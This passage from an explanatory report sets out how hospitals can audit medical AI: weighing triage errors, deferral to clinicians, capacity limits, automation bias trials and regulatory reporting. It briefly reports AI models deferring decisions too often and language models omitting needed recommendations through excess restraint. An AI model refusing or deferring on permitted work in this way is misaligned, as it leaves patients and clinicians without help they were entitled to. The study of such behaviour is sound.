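A hospital can first run a model without showing staff the results, as one of the sepsis studies described earlier did, so that the outcomes reflect ordinary care. To evaluate a model in use, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns caregivers to work with or without the model. The trial compares the outcomes of the two sets of patients, so its result does not depend on whether the predictions came true. Comparing outcomes before and after the model's introduction is easier but less reliable, because other treatments and policies may also have changed. Developers can also predict each patient's outcome with and without the treatment. In the radiotherapy example, this would have identified the patients likely to benefit.

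## Decisions with several options, limited capacity or a clinician in between

The threshold formula assumes one decision-maker who either acts or does not, and who can act as often as the threshold requires. Much medical AI does not meet these conditions. A triage tool chooses among several levels of urgency, a chatbot gives a page of advice, a hospital may run out of beds, and a doctor may overrule the software. In these cases, a single ratio weighing missed cases against false alarms covers only part of the decision.

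### More than two levels

The ChatGPT Health test used a four-level scale, from staying at home (A) to leaving for the emergency department (D). An answer can therefore be wrong in 12 ways, and someone has to decide how bad each one is. The penalties below are invented, and their unit is one needless doctor's appointment.

| Correct level | Advice: A, stay at home | Advice: B, appointment in weeks | Advice: C, seen within 48 hours | Advice: D, emergency department |
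|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 50 | 48 | 40 | 0 |

One of the 12 costs is the unit, so a hospital has to agree on 11 numbers. A yes-or-no decision needs one number, a three-level scale needs five and a five-level scale needs 19.

With a full table, the best advice is still the option with the lowest expected loss. Suppose a patient has a 10% probability of belonging in level A, 30% in B, 45% in C and 15% in D. Level C is the most likely, but advising it has an expected loss of 6.9, compared with 5.15 for advising the emergency department.

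The invented table follows a pattern that makes it easier to agree on. Each boundary between two levels has one cost for stopping short of it and another for overshooting it, and an error that crosses several boundaries costs the sum. Telling an emergency patient to stay at home costs 40 + 8 + 2 = 50. A hospital that accepts this pattern needs only five numbers: a cost ratio for each boundary (2:1, 4:1 and 8:1) and two for the boundaries' relative importance. Each ratio gives an ordinary threshold. With the 8:1 ratio, the tool should advise the emergency department when the probability of an emergency is at least 1 / (1 + 8), or 11%.

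Quintana, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models*, extended decision curves to models that classify patients with diarrhoea in Bangladesh as having severe, some or no dehydration. They drew one curve for severe dehydration against the rest and another for any dehydration against none. For severe dehydration, which needs intravenous fluids, they considered thresholds of 5% to 15% reasonable, which means a miss is about 6 to 19 times as bad as a false alarm. For any dehydration they used thresholds of 60% to 80%, which means a false alarm is 1.5 to 4 times as bad as a miss.

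To get a single score, they divided each net benefit by the prevalence, so that a perfect model scores 1, and averaged it over the range of thresholds. They then took a weighted average of the two results, giving severe dehydration about twice the importance of any dehydration. The new model for children under five scored 38% to 52% of the maximum, depending on the assumed distribution of clinicians' thresholds, and the model for older patients scored 47% to 64%. Both models beat the World Health Organization's rules regardless of the importance weights.

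The separate curves are more trustworthy than the combined score. Averaging over thresholds compares net benefits that may represent different amounts of health, the same problem as with Brier curves. Dividing by prevalence also changes what the importance weights mean. If 10% of patients have severe dehydration and 50% have any dehydration, weights of 2:1 make finding one severe case worth ten times as much as finding one case of any dehydration. Quintana and colleagues acknowledge that the score needs information about clinicians' preferences that decision curves were designed to do without. They did not need this information to rank their models, because the new models were better on both curves.

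Adding up boundaries can also misrepresent the harm. In the invented table, making an emergency patient wait weeks is only 20% more harmful than making them wait two days (48 against 40), because the extra delay adds the same 8 units as it does for a patient who belongs in C. For someone with a failing airway, the extra delay could be fatal. A hospital that wants its table to reflect this difference has to fill in the whole table instead of adding up boundaries.

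Triage researchers often use a ready-made weighting instead. *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool* prefers quadratic weights because moving a patient from red to yellow is a lesser error than moving one from red to green. Quadratic weights count an error of one level as 1, of two levels as 4 and of three levels as 9. They treat errors in both directions alike, a cost ratio of 1:1. All 33 of ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies in the original test were rated one level too low. Each would therefore count the same as telling a healthy person to book an appointment, and a ninth as much as sending that person to the emergency department.

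Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, objects that such weights greatly understate one-level disagreements. *Validity and Reliability of the Emergency Severity Index in a Spanish Hospital* partly answers the objection by penalising disagreements at the most urgent levels most heavily. Another option is to merge levels, as *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* does by comparing categories 2 and 3 with 4 and 5. This restores a single ratio, but confusing categories 2 and 3 then carries no penalty. An auditor with limited data could analyse the most dangerous boundary in full, as Yamin and colleagues did for emergency referrals, and report the other errors as counts.

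### Handing the decision back

An AI can also decline to decide and refer the case to a person. If this has a fixed cost, d, then deferring is the best choice whenever the probability of disease lies between

d / cost of a false negative and 1 − d / cost of a false positive

In the earlier example, with losses of 8 for a miss and 2 for a false alarm, the range for deferring disappears if d, the loss from deferring, is above 1.6, and the AI should then always decide. An audit that leaves out d will favour an AI that defers too often, as several models did when Yamin and colleagues asked them for diagnoses.

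In a decision curve, the analyst can deduct the burden of human review as test harm, a term that *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) extends to any burden specific to one strategy. The burden of review includes more than the reviewer's time, because the reviewer also makes mistakes and may be influenced by the deferral itself.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 American hospital clinicians. Each read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They handled three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers showed half of the clinicians every AI prediction. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few of the right ones. These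 are the error rates for the predictions that the system would withhold:

| | Sick patients left untreated | Healthy patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 31% | 40% |
| Clinician shown the AI's prediction | 41% | 55% |
| Clinician told that the AI defers | 42% | 41% |

("Healthy" here means without the condition.) Deferral removed the extra false alarms but not the extra missed cases, even though the clinicians had confirmed that a deferral did not indicate whether the condition was present. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians still took it as a sign that the condition was absent.

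The value of deferral therefore depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Take 100 decisions about sick patients and 100 about healthy ones. Compared with clinicians working alone, showing the AI's wrong predictions adds 10 misses and 15 false alarms, while deferring adds 11 misses and one false alarm. If a miss and a false alarm count equally, deferral roughly halves the added harm, from 25 units to 12. If a miss counts ten times as much, the added harm is nearly the same, at 115 units with wrong predictions and 111 with deferral. This near-tie is approximate, because the rates are uncertain by about ten percentage points or more in either direction. In an exploratory analysis, clinicians who had used such tools before missed 2 percentage points more cases after a deferral than without AI, compared with 13 points more for the others. Experience might solve the problem, but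 the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

### Advice with many parts

A written answer to a medical question has no single operating point, because it may recommend a blood test, a drug and a follow-up visit but leave out the scan that mattered most. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores each action separately. It uses 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford and lists 4,249 actions that a doctor might consider in response. Three physicians rated the harm that would follow from taking or omitting each action. A model makes an error of commission if it recommends a harmful action and an error of omission if it leaves out a beneficial one.

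The researchers tested 31 language models, most of them released in 2025. The worst model made at least one severely harmful error in 22% of cases, and the best did so in about 9%. Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors. They would have made up 63.9% if a program had picked actions at random, so most of the imbalance comes from the list of actions and how few of them each answer includes. The remaining difference of about 13 percentage points suggests that the models were better at avoiding dangerous actions than at including essential ones.

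No probability or threshold enters this scoring, but it still assumes a weighting. A mild error counts 1, a moderate one 5 and a severe one 25, and the safety score for a case is:

1 − (weighted errors, up to a maximum of 25) / 25

An answer with one moderate omission and three mildly harmful recommendations has 8 points of error and scores 0.68. An omission and a harmful recommendation of equal severity count the same. The weight of one relative to the other comes from the physicians' ratings and varies between actions, which is more realistic than using one ratio for all medicine. Omitting a critical test counts 25 times as much as recommending a mildly harmful one, while omitting a trivial test may count less than recommending a dangerous drug.

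Other scoring choices are harder to defend as anyone's values. The physicians rated only medical harm to the patient, so a needless scan that is merely expensive carries little penalty. Actions of uncertain value don't lower the safety score, although a separate measure called Restraint penalises them. Both choices favour models that recommend many actions. Because of the maximum, once a model has made one severe error in a case, further severe errors don't lower its score. Wu and colleagues chose the weights in advance and found that the five best models stayed much the same under similar weights. That supports the ranking, but it does not show that doctors or patients consider five moderate harms as bad as one severe harm.

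The omissions could reflect missing knowledge or caution, and one experiment helps to separate the two. The researchers told some models either to limit their recommendations and avoid harm at all costs, or to maximise benefit and minimise harm. GPT-5 became safer when it recommended more freely, so missing knowledge can't explain all of its omissions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already less restrained, became less safe. Across models and combinations of models, safety was highest at intermediate levels of restraint. To get an actual cost ratio, an auditor could have a model estimate how likely each listed action is to help and compare the estimates with what it recommends. But this treats the actions as separate decisions, when the result of one test often determines whether the next is worthwhile.

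### When capacity runs out

Suppose the invented clinic, which judges one missed case to be as bad as 10 false alarms, can treat only 49 of its 1,000 patients. Its original cut-off would select 135. If it treats the first 49 of those to arrive, it will treat about 15 sick patients and 34 healthy ones, for a net benefit of 0.011. If it moves to the high cut-off, which selects exactly 49, it will treat 30 sick patients and 19 healthy ones, for a net benefit of 0.028. With unlimited capacity, it could treat all 135, for a net benefit of 0.031.

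Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the net benefit achievable under a capacity limit the realised net benefit, and provide formulas for calculating it before a model is used. They distinguish an absolute limit, such as three free intensive care beds, from a relative one, such as surgical beds that staff can convert for patients at very high risk. Converting beds recovers some of the lost net benefit, but false positives then carry a higher penalty.

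Treating the clinic's other 86 patients above the original cut-off would find 10 more cases and cause 76 more false alarms, which is worthwhile at 10:1. If a false alarm in a borrowed place did twice the harm, the ratio there would fall to 5:1, and the harm from the 76 false alarms would outweigh the benefit of finding the 10 cases. The clinic should then use borrowed places only for patients whose risk is above 17%, instead of the usual 9%.

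When ordinary places run short, a patient who takes the last one displaces somebody else. If the next person in the queue has a 20% risk, the last place should go only to someone at higher risk, so the effective threshold is 20%. It rises further when sicker patients are waiting. An auditor who read this cut-off in the usual way would infer a ratio of 4:1 and might accuse the clinic of caring too little about missed cases, even though the clinic still holds to 10:1 and only lacks places. Before inferring values from a cut-off, an auditor therefore has to check whether anyone was free to lower it.

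*Beyond predictive metrics* gives an example with no fixed cut-off, in which a care provider sees the two patients at highest risk each day. Calibration hardly matters there because only the ranking of the patients affects who gets seen. In the underlying study, *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, the provider saw about the same number of patients with a model that had an AUC of 0.85 as with one that had an AUC of 0.73, but the better model anticipated far more of the hospital readmissions that the visits were meant to prevent. Ignoring capacity limits tends to make a new technology look too good, as *Quantifying the Impact of Capacity Constraints in Economic Evaluations* found for precision medicine.

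Attention is also a limited resource. Staff who receive many false alerts, as from the sepsis model described earlier, may start to dismiss true ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. Net benefit normally assumes that staff act on every alert, whatever the number. Suppose instead that the invented clinic's staff act on 90% of alerts at the original cut-off but only 70% at the low one, which raises many more:

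| Cut-off | Sick patients flagged | Sick patients treated | Healthy patients treated | Harm at 30:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 36 | 86 | 506 |
| Low | 45 | 31.5 | 133 | 688 |

At 30:1, the low cut-off was better when staff acted on every alert. With these response rates, staff using it treat fewer sick patients and more healthy ones than they would with the original cut-off, so it is worse at any ratio. The response rates are invented, and a hospital would have to measure its own. The loss will be smaller if staff are less likely to dismiss true alerts than false ones.

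### Which advice doctors follow

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026), tested whether doctors catch errors in an AI's advice. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

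The physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The share of correct leading diagnoses was 90.5% with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, reasoning scores in those cases were about 28 points lower. The advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

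Liu and colleagues cite the trial as a reason to doubt that clinicians' oversight can make up for a model's faults. The trial is good evidence that trained doctors do not catch every error, but it does not show that they would do better without AI, since both groups had it and real AI advice is rarely wrong half the time. The accuracy scores combine missed diagnoses with false ones, so they cannot be used to calculate net benefit.

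In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured how often doctors follow good and bad advice from an AI. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians switched to the AI's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept their own answer 65% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong.

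The sources strongly affected both rates. Physicians who thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer kept their own correct answer in 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random. Still, adding citations may change the errors that reach patients without changing the AI's answers.

### A decision curve for the team

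Patients receive the care their clinicians decide on, so a hospital needs to know the net benefit of clinicians and AI working together. The most direct method is a trial that randomly assigns clinicians to work with or without the AI. The analyst counts true and false positives from the clinicians' actions rather than the AI's recommendations, and puts those counts into the usual net benefit formula at each threshold. If using the AI takes extra time, the analyst subtracts that burden as test harm.

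Without a trial, a hospital can make a rough estimate from the error rates of both parties and the rates at which clinicians follow advice. Suppose that clinicians in the invented clinic find 70% of sick patients on their own and treat 10% of healthy ones by mistake. The AI, at its original cut-off, finds 80% and also has a false-positive rate of 10%. Suppose also that the two make their mistakes independently and that the clinicians follow advice at the rates Chanda and colleagues measured. The 50 sick patients then divide as follows:

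- The AI flags 40. The clinicians would have treated 28 of them anyway, and the advice persuades them to treat about 8 of the other 12.
- The AI misses 10. The clinicians would have treated 7 of them, and they keep to that decision for between 4 and 5.

The team therefore treats about 40 of the 50. The same calculation for the 950 healthy patients gives about 70 false positives. The last three columns show net benefit per 1,000 patients.

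| Who decides | Sick patients treated | Healthy patients treated | At 5:1 | At 10:1 | At 30:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 35 | 95 | 16.0 | 25.5 | 31.8 |
| AI alone | 40 | 95 | 21.0 | 30.5 | 36.8 |
| Clinicians with AI | 40 | 70 | 26.0 | 33.0 | 37.7 |
| Nobody; treat everyone | 50 | 950 | −140.0 | −45.0 | 18.3 |

The team does best at all three ratios, mainly because clinicians and AI correct each other's false alarms. This result depends on their mistakes being independent. If the clinicians on their own would also miss all ten patients the AI misses, the team would treat only about 38 sick patients. With the same number of false alarms, its net benefit at 30:1 would be 35.7, below that of the AI alone. Randomised trials summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026) likewise found that physicians working with a language model did not automatically outperform the model alone.

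The estimate also assumes that clinicians follow alarms and reassurance at the same rates. The experiment with deferrals suggests that this assumption is unsafe, because the AI's message changed missed cases and false alarms by different amounts. A hospital should measure separately how often its clinicians dismiss a correct alarm and how often they accept a false all-clear.

An analyst can redraw a model's own decision curve for any cut-off from stored scores, but the curve for the clinician and model as a team requires new observations. Lowering the cut-off produces alarms that no clinician has yet seen, and may change how clinicians respond to the other alarms. A hospital choosing a cut-off for the team therefore has to pick a few candidates in advance and try each one with its staff.

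## How to run an audit

A hospital that uses a medical AI, or is about to buy one, can combine these tools into a single audit. A regulator could follow the same steps with cases from several hospitals:

1. Name the decision and the people it affects.
2. Fix the endorsed range of cost ratios before seeing any results.
3. Collect local cases that clinicians have reviewed.
4. Obtain the AI's probabilities and its decisions separately.
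5. Estimate the implied ratio, with an interval, and compare it with the endorsed range.
6. Calculate the price of any gap.
7. Repeat the tests with other wordings, after updates and at regular intervals.

### Before the first result

The auditor should record the specific decision that an alert prompts, such as "a nurse examines the patient within 30 minutes," because the harm of a false alarm depends on what staff do about it. "Detecting sepsis" is too vague to audit because it doesn't describe an action that people can weigh. The auditor should also record who receives the advice, who waits longer when staff respond to a false alarm, and whether the audit counts patients or alerts.

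Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, advise researchers to choose thresholds with clinical experts and patient advisory groups, who should consider the benefits and harms of the particular treatment. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, warn that researchers often choose thresholds ad hoc or by a purely statistical rule. They recommend considering a range of acceptable thresholds, even when planning a study's sample size.

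The hospital should write down each group's range before anyone runs the AI. If a committee already knows that the product behaves as if one missed case were as bad as 12 false alarms, it can easily find reasons to endorse that ratio. For the same reason, the hospital should decide in advance how large a gap would justify changing the product.

### Collecting cases and answers

The audit needs two sets of cases. The set used to measure harm must be a representative sample of local patients with known outcomes, preferably from a period when the AI could not influence their care. If no test settles the diagnosis, two clinicians who have not seen the AI's advice should judge each case independently, and the auditor should report how often they disagree.

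To estimate a language model's implied ratio, the auditor needs cases close to the endorsed threshold, where the decision could go either way. The auditor doesn't need to know the outcomes of these cases. Yamin and colleagues compared each model's decisions only with its own probabilities, so they could use all 1,248 of their triage cases, including those whose correct answer was disputed.

The auditor should test the finished product with the instructions that staff or patients will use, since the same model can behave differently in another product. The auditor should ask for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, and the probability question should not mention the consequences of errors or the possible actions. For software with a visible score and cut-off, the auditor can skip this step and read the ratio from the ROC curve or from outcomes near the cut-off.

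An interval shows how much the estimated ratio could vary by chance. Yamin and colleagues used the bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws cases at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and re-estimates the ratio each time. The middle 95% of the estimates form the interval. If the auditor wrote several versions of each case, the computer should draw each case with all its versions. Otherwise the interval will be too narrow.

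In the earlier worked example, an AI treated 27 of 100 patients whose risk it put at 10% and 73 of 100 whose risk it put at 30%, which implied a ratio of 4:1. If those were 200 different patients, the 95% interval runs from about 3.3:1 to 4.9:1. A hospital that endorses 9:1 to 19:1 can therefore conclude that the AI requires a higher stated risk before treating than the hospital would. Two hundred cases are enough here only because their stated risks are close to the AI's threshold. The interval accounts only for chance, so the auditor should also check the result against patients' outcomes.

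### The price of a gap

A difference between two ratios does not show how much harm patients suffer. The auditor can measure that in net benefit, calculated at the endorsed threshold:

price of the gap = net benefit of the best reachable operating point − net benefit of the actual one

"Reachable" covers every cut-off on the current model and every other model the hospital could realistically adopt. Moving the current model's cut-off to its best position recovers part of the loss, and recovering the rest requires a better model.

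Suppose a hospital with 5% prevalence runs the vendor's software from the earlier example at point A, where it finds 40 cases and raises 95 false alarms per 1,000 patients. The hospital could move to point B, where the software finds 44 cases and raises 190 false alarms. A hypothetical rival product finds 45 cases and raises 114 false alarms. The people the hospital consulted endorse ratios from 20:1 to 50:1. The table gives net benefit per 1,000 patients in missed-case equivalents, so a gain of 1 is as good as finding one more case with no extra false alarms.

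| | At 20:1 | At 30:1 | At 50:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit at A | 35.25 | 36.83 | 38.10 |
| Net benefit at B | 34.50 | 37.67 | 40.20 |
| Net benefit of the rival | 39.30 | 41.20 | 42.72 |
| Change from moving A to B | −0.75 | +0.83 | +2.10 |
| Price: recoverable by moving the cut-off | 0 | 0.83 | 2.10 |
| Price: needs a better model | 4.05 | 3.53 | 2.52 |
| Total price | 4.05 | 4.37 | 4.62 |

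Moving to B is worthwhile only at ratios above about 24:1, and people endorsed ratios on both sides of that figure. If the clinicians endorse 20:1 and the patients 50:1, the software's current cut-off is right for the clinicians but wrong for the patients, and more data on its accuracy would not settle which cut-off to use.

The auditor should report this disagreement, including the break-even ratio of 24:1 and which groups are on each side. Averaging the three columns would hide it, and 30:1 has no special authority just because it is the middle ratio. Someone responsible for the service then has to decide whose ratio applies. Everyone in this example would gain from the rival product, so the hospital could agree to replace the software without resolving the disagreement about B.

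If there is no competing model, the auditor can compare the software with perfect prediction, which would have a net benefit of 50 here. At 30:1, point A falls 13.2 short of that. A better model could add at most this much, and real models may not come close.

If a language model gives only decisions, the auditor can ask it for probabilities, draw an ROC curve from them, and compare the model's actual decisions with the best point on that curve. The decisions may lie below the curve, as ChatGPT Health's did relative to GPT-5-mini's curve. The first part of the loss then includes harm from inconsistent decisions as well as from the wrong weighting. Applying a cut-off outside the model would recover both, whereas telling the model to weigh misses more heavily might correct the weighting but leave the inconsistency. The auditor should choose the best cut-off on one half of the cases and measure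 the loss on the other half, to avoid an optimistic result.

### How many cases

Measuring the effect of a gap between the implied and endorsed ratios takes far more cases than estimating the implied ratio. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues consider these numbers only a starting point, since precision also depends on the model and the setting. They simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated COVID-19 model, each with 100 patients, of whom about 43 deteriorated. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0% to 30% across the studies. A hospital that endorses a ratio of 30:1 has a threshold of 3%, so studies of that size could not show whether the model's predicted risks are accurate near that threshold.

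Whittle and colleagues give formulas for the number of patients needed to measure performance at a threshold. For sensitivity it is:

patients needed = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (standard error² × prevalence)

The standard error is the desired width of the 95% interval divided by 3.92. To measure the sensitivity at A (80%) with an interval ten percentage points wide, the hospital needs about 4,900 patients, about 245 of them sick. Measuring specificity takes only about 150 patients, because nearly everyone is healthy. With 100 sick patients, the interval for sensitivity would run from 72% to 88%, the sensitivity at B.

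They also give a formula for standardised net benefit, which is net benefit divided by prevalence. In a COVID-19 example, they aim for an interval 0.2 wide, which would take about 1,280 patients for point A at 30:1. But at 5% prevalence, a width of 0.2 equals ten missed-case equivalents per 1,000 patients, and A and B differ by less than one.

Comparing A and B on the same patients is more efficient, since only patients whose scores fall between the two cut-offs affect the result. But only 4 of every 1,000 patients studied are both sick and in that range. At 30:1, the confidence interval for the gain of 0.83 would run from −3.1 to 4.8 in a study of 1,000 patients and from −0.4 to 2.1 in one of 10,000. The study would need about 23,000 patients for the interval to exclude zero.

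A hospital that waited for 23,000 reviewed cases might never finish its audit. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) proposes two other ways to plan a study, both of which account for prior uncertainty about the model's performance. The hospital can aim for a high probability, such as 90%, that the study will identify the strategy with the highest net benefit. Or it can calculate the value of information, which is how much net benefit it can expect to gain by deciding after the study instead of before it. In the paper's example, also about COVID-19, the conventional method required 1,056 patients, mainly to measure calibration precisely, while the value-of-information calculation required considerably fewer. About 43% of the patients in that example deteriorated, so neither sample size would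 suit a clinic where 5% are sick.

If the rates in the table are the true ones, a study of 1,000 patients would correctly show B to be better at 30:1 about 62% of the time, and a study of 10,000 about 90% of the time. If the software is used on 50,000 patients a year, the loss from mistakenly keeping A would be about 42 missed-case equivalents a year, and the larger study would reduce the expected loss from about 16 to 4. The hospital can weigh that gain against the work of reviewing 9,000 more cases. For a service with 2,000 patients a year, the larger study would hardly be worth doing.

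### What a pass means

An AI passes if its implied ratio lies within the endorsed range and the recoverable part of the loss is too small to matter. Failing to find a difference does not show that the loss is small. The study of 1,000 patients above could easily find no difference between A and B, but its interval would still include a loss of nearly five missed-case equivalents per 1,000 patients from staying at A. The auditor should report the largest loss consistent with the data and compare it with the limit that the hospital set in advance.

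An AI can pass the audit without being accurate. At 20:1, the vendor's software passes because A is its best cut-off, but using the rival product would be equivalent to finding four more cases per 1,000 patients. Software that passes on overall results may still harm a group with higher risks or different stakes, so the auditor should repeat the calculation for each group large enough to study.

A model that passes at one setting also may not respond correctly when the hospital changes that setting. Yamin and colleagues point out that testing only the default can make a poorly controlled model look acceptable, if its default happens to match the evaluator's preference, and can make a model that follows instructions well look unsafe. They recommend testing a range of priorities and reporting the whole trade-off curve. Liu and colleagues similarly call for evaluations of clinical language models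 to report the default operating point and test several phrasings and cost ratios. If the hospital may later change its policy from 20:1 to 50:1, the auditor should test both instructions now.

### Repeating the audit

The auditor should run the paraphrase tests in the first audit and again whenever the hospital edits its instructions. The auditor should also do a new audit whenever the model is updated, even if the instructions stay the same. The hospital can run its stored cases through the new version and compare the results with the earlier ones, without reviewing any patients again. It should keep those cases private, because the test would be worthless if a developer trained the model on them.

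In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs to file a supplementary application to change an approved device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, no application is needed if the change follows a plan that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already authorised and the device remains safe and effective. These plans include performance requirements and certain labelling or notification requirements. A hospital should ask for every notice issued under such a plan and treat it as a reason to repeat the audit.

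Stored cases gradually stop resembling current patients, so the hospital also needs a fresh sample, perhaps once a year and after any change in equipment or in the kind of patients it sees. Between audits, it can monitor the share of patients the AI flags. A sudden change in that share is a good reason to investigate, although it does not show whether the threshold, the patients or the accuracy of the probabilities has changed.

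### What rules and reporting standards require

No major rule or reporting standard discussed here requires developers to state a cost ratio, but some require information that an auditor could use to work one out.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. One condition is that professionals can review the basis of a recommendation instead of relying primarily on the software. FDA recommends that developers meet this condition by describing the intended users and patients, the inputs, the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The list does not include a cost ratio or an operating point, although a validation study might report the operating point. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the condition, and software that advises patients directly counts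 as a device. The law firm Greenberg Traurig suggests in *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* that developers may now have more freedom than under the previous version to decide how much detail they disclose about their algorithms.

For devices, FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), written with the Canadian and British regulators, sets out voluntary principles. The principles encourage manufacturers to communicate performance, risks, known biases and confidence intervals, explain how a hospital can test the device locally, and notify users of updates. This would help an auditor, but the principles do not mention how the manufacturer weighed missed cases against false alarms.

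A January 2025 draft guidance on applications to market AI-enabled devices comes closer. Where users can configure a device, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer describe the alert thresholds and any predefined operating points, give the performance at each, and explain how it selected them for the device's intended use. A cost ratio would fit in that explanation, though the draft does not ask for one. The recommendation is not binding, and it covers what manufacturers tell the FDA, which a hospital may never see. The FDA has put the draft on a list of guidance to finalise.

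The EU AI Act classifies systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Their providers must declare the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, and describe in the technical documentation what the system is designed to optimise for. An auditor who can read that documentation might learn which tuning rule the developer used, and therefore what ratio it implies between the weights of a missed case and a false alarm. But the Act does not prescribe a measure that weighs these two errors, and a hospital that receives only an AUC cannot tell where on the ROC curve the system operates.

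TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for papers about prediction models, requires authors who classify patients to explain how they chose their thresholds. An author can satisfy this requirement by writing "we maximised the Youden index", without mentioning the cost ratio that this choice implies. The checklist also requires authors to justify the size of a validation study, as *powerROC* (2025), a paper about a planning tool for such studies, points out.

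The 2025 guidance on performance measures by Van Calster, Collins and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* recommends reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, the distribution of predicted risks, and net benefit with a decision curve. Readers can then apply their own ratio for weighing missed cases against false alarms, which is more useful than learning the developer's. However, a decision curve for a model's probabilities does not describe a product that shows only a recommendation based on a fixed cut-off.

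Until the rules change, a hospital can put its own requirements in the purchase contract. It should ask for the sensitivity and specificity at the default operating point and at one cut-off on each side, the prevalence in the study that produced them, and the reason for choosing that default. With those figures and its own prevalence, it can calculate bounds on the implied ratio before installing the system.
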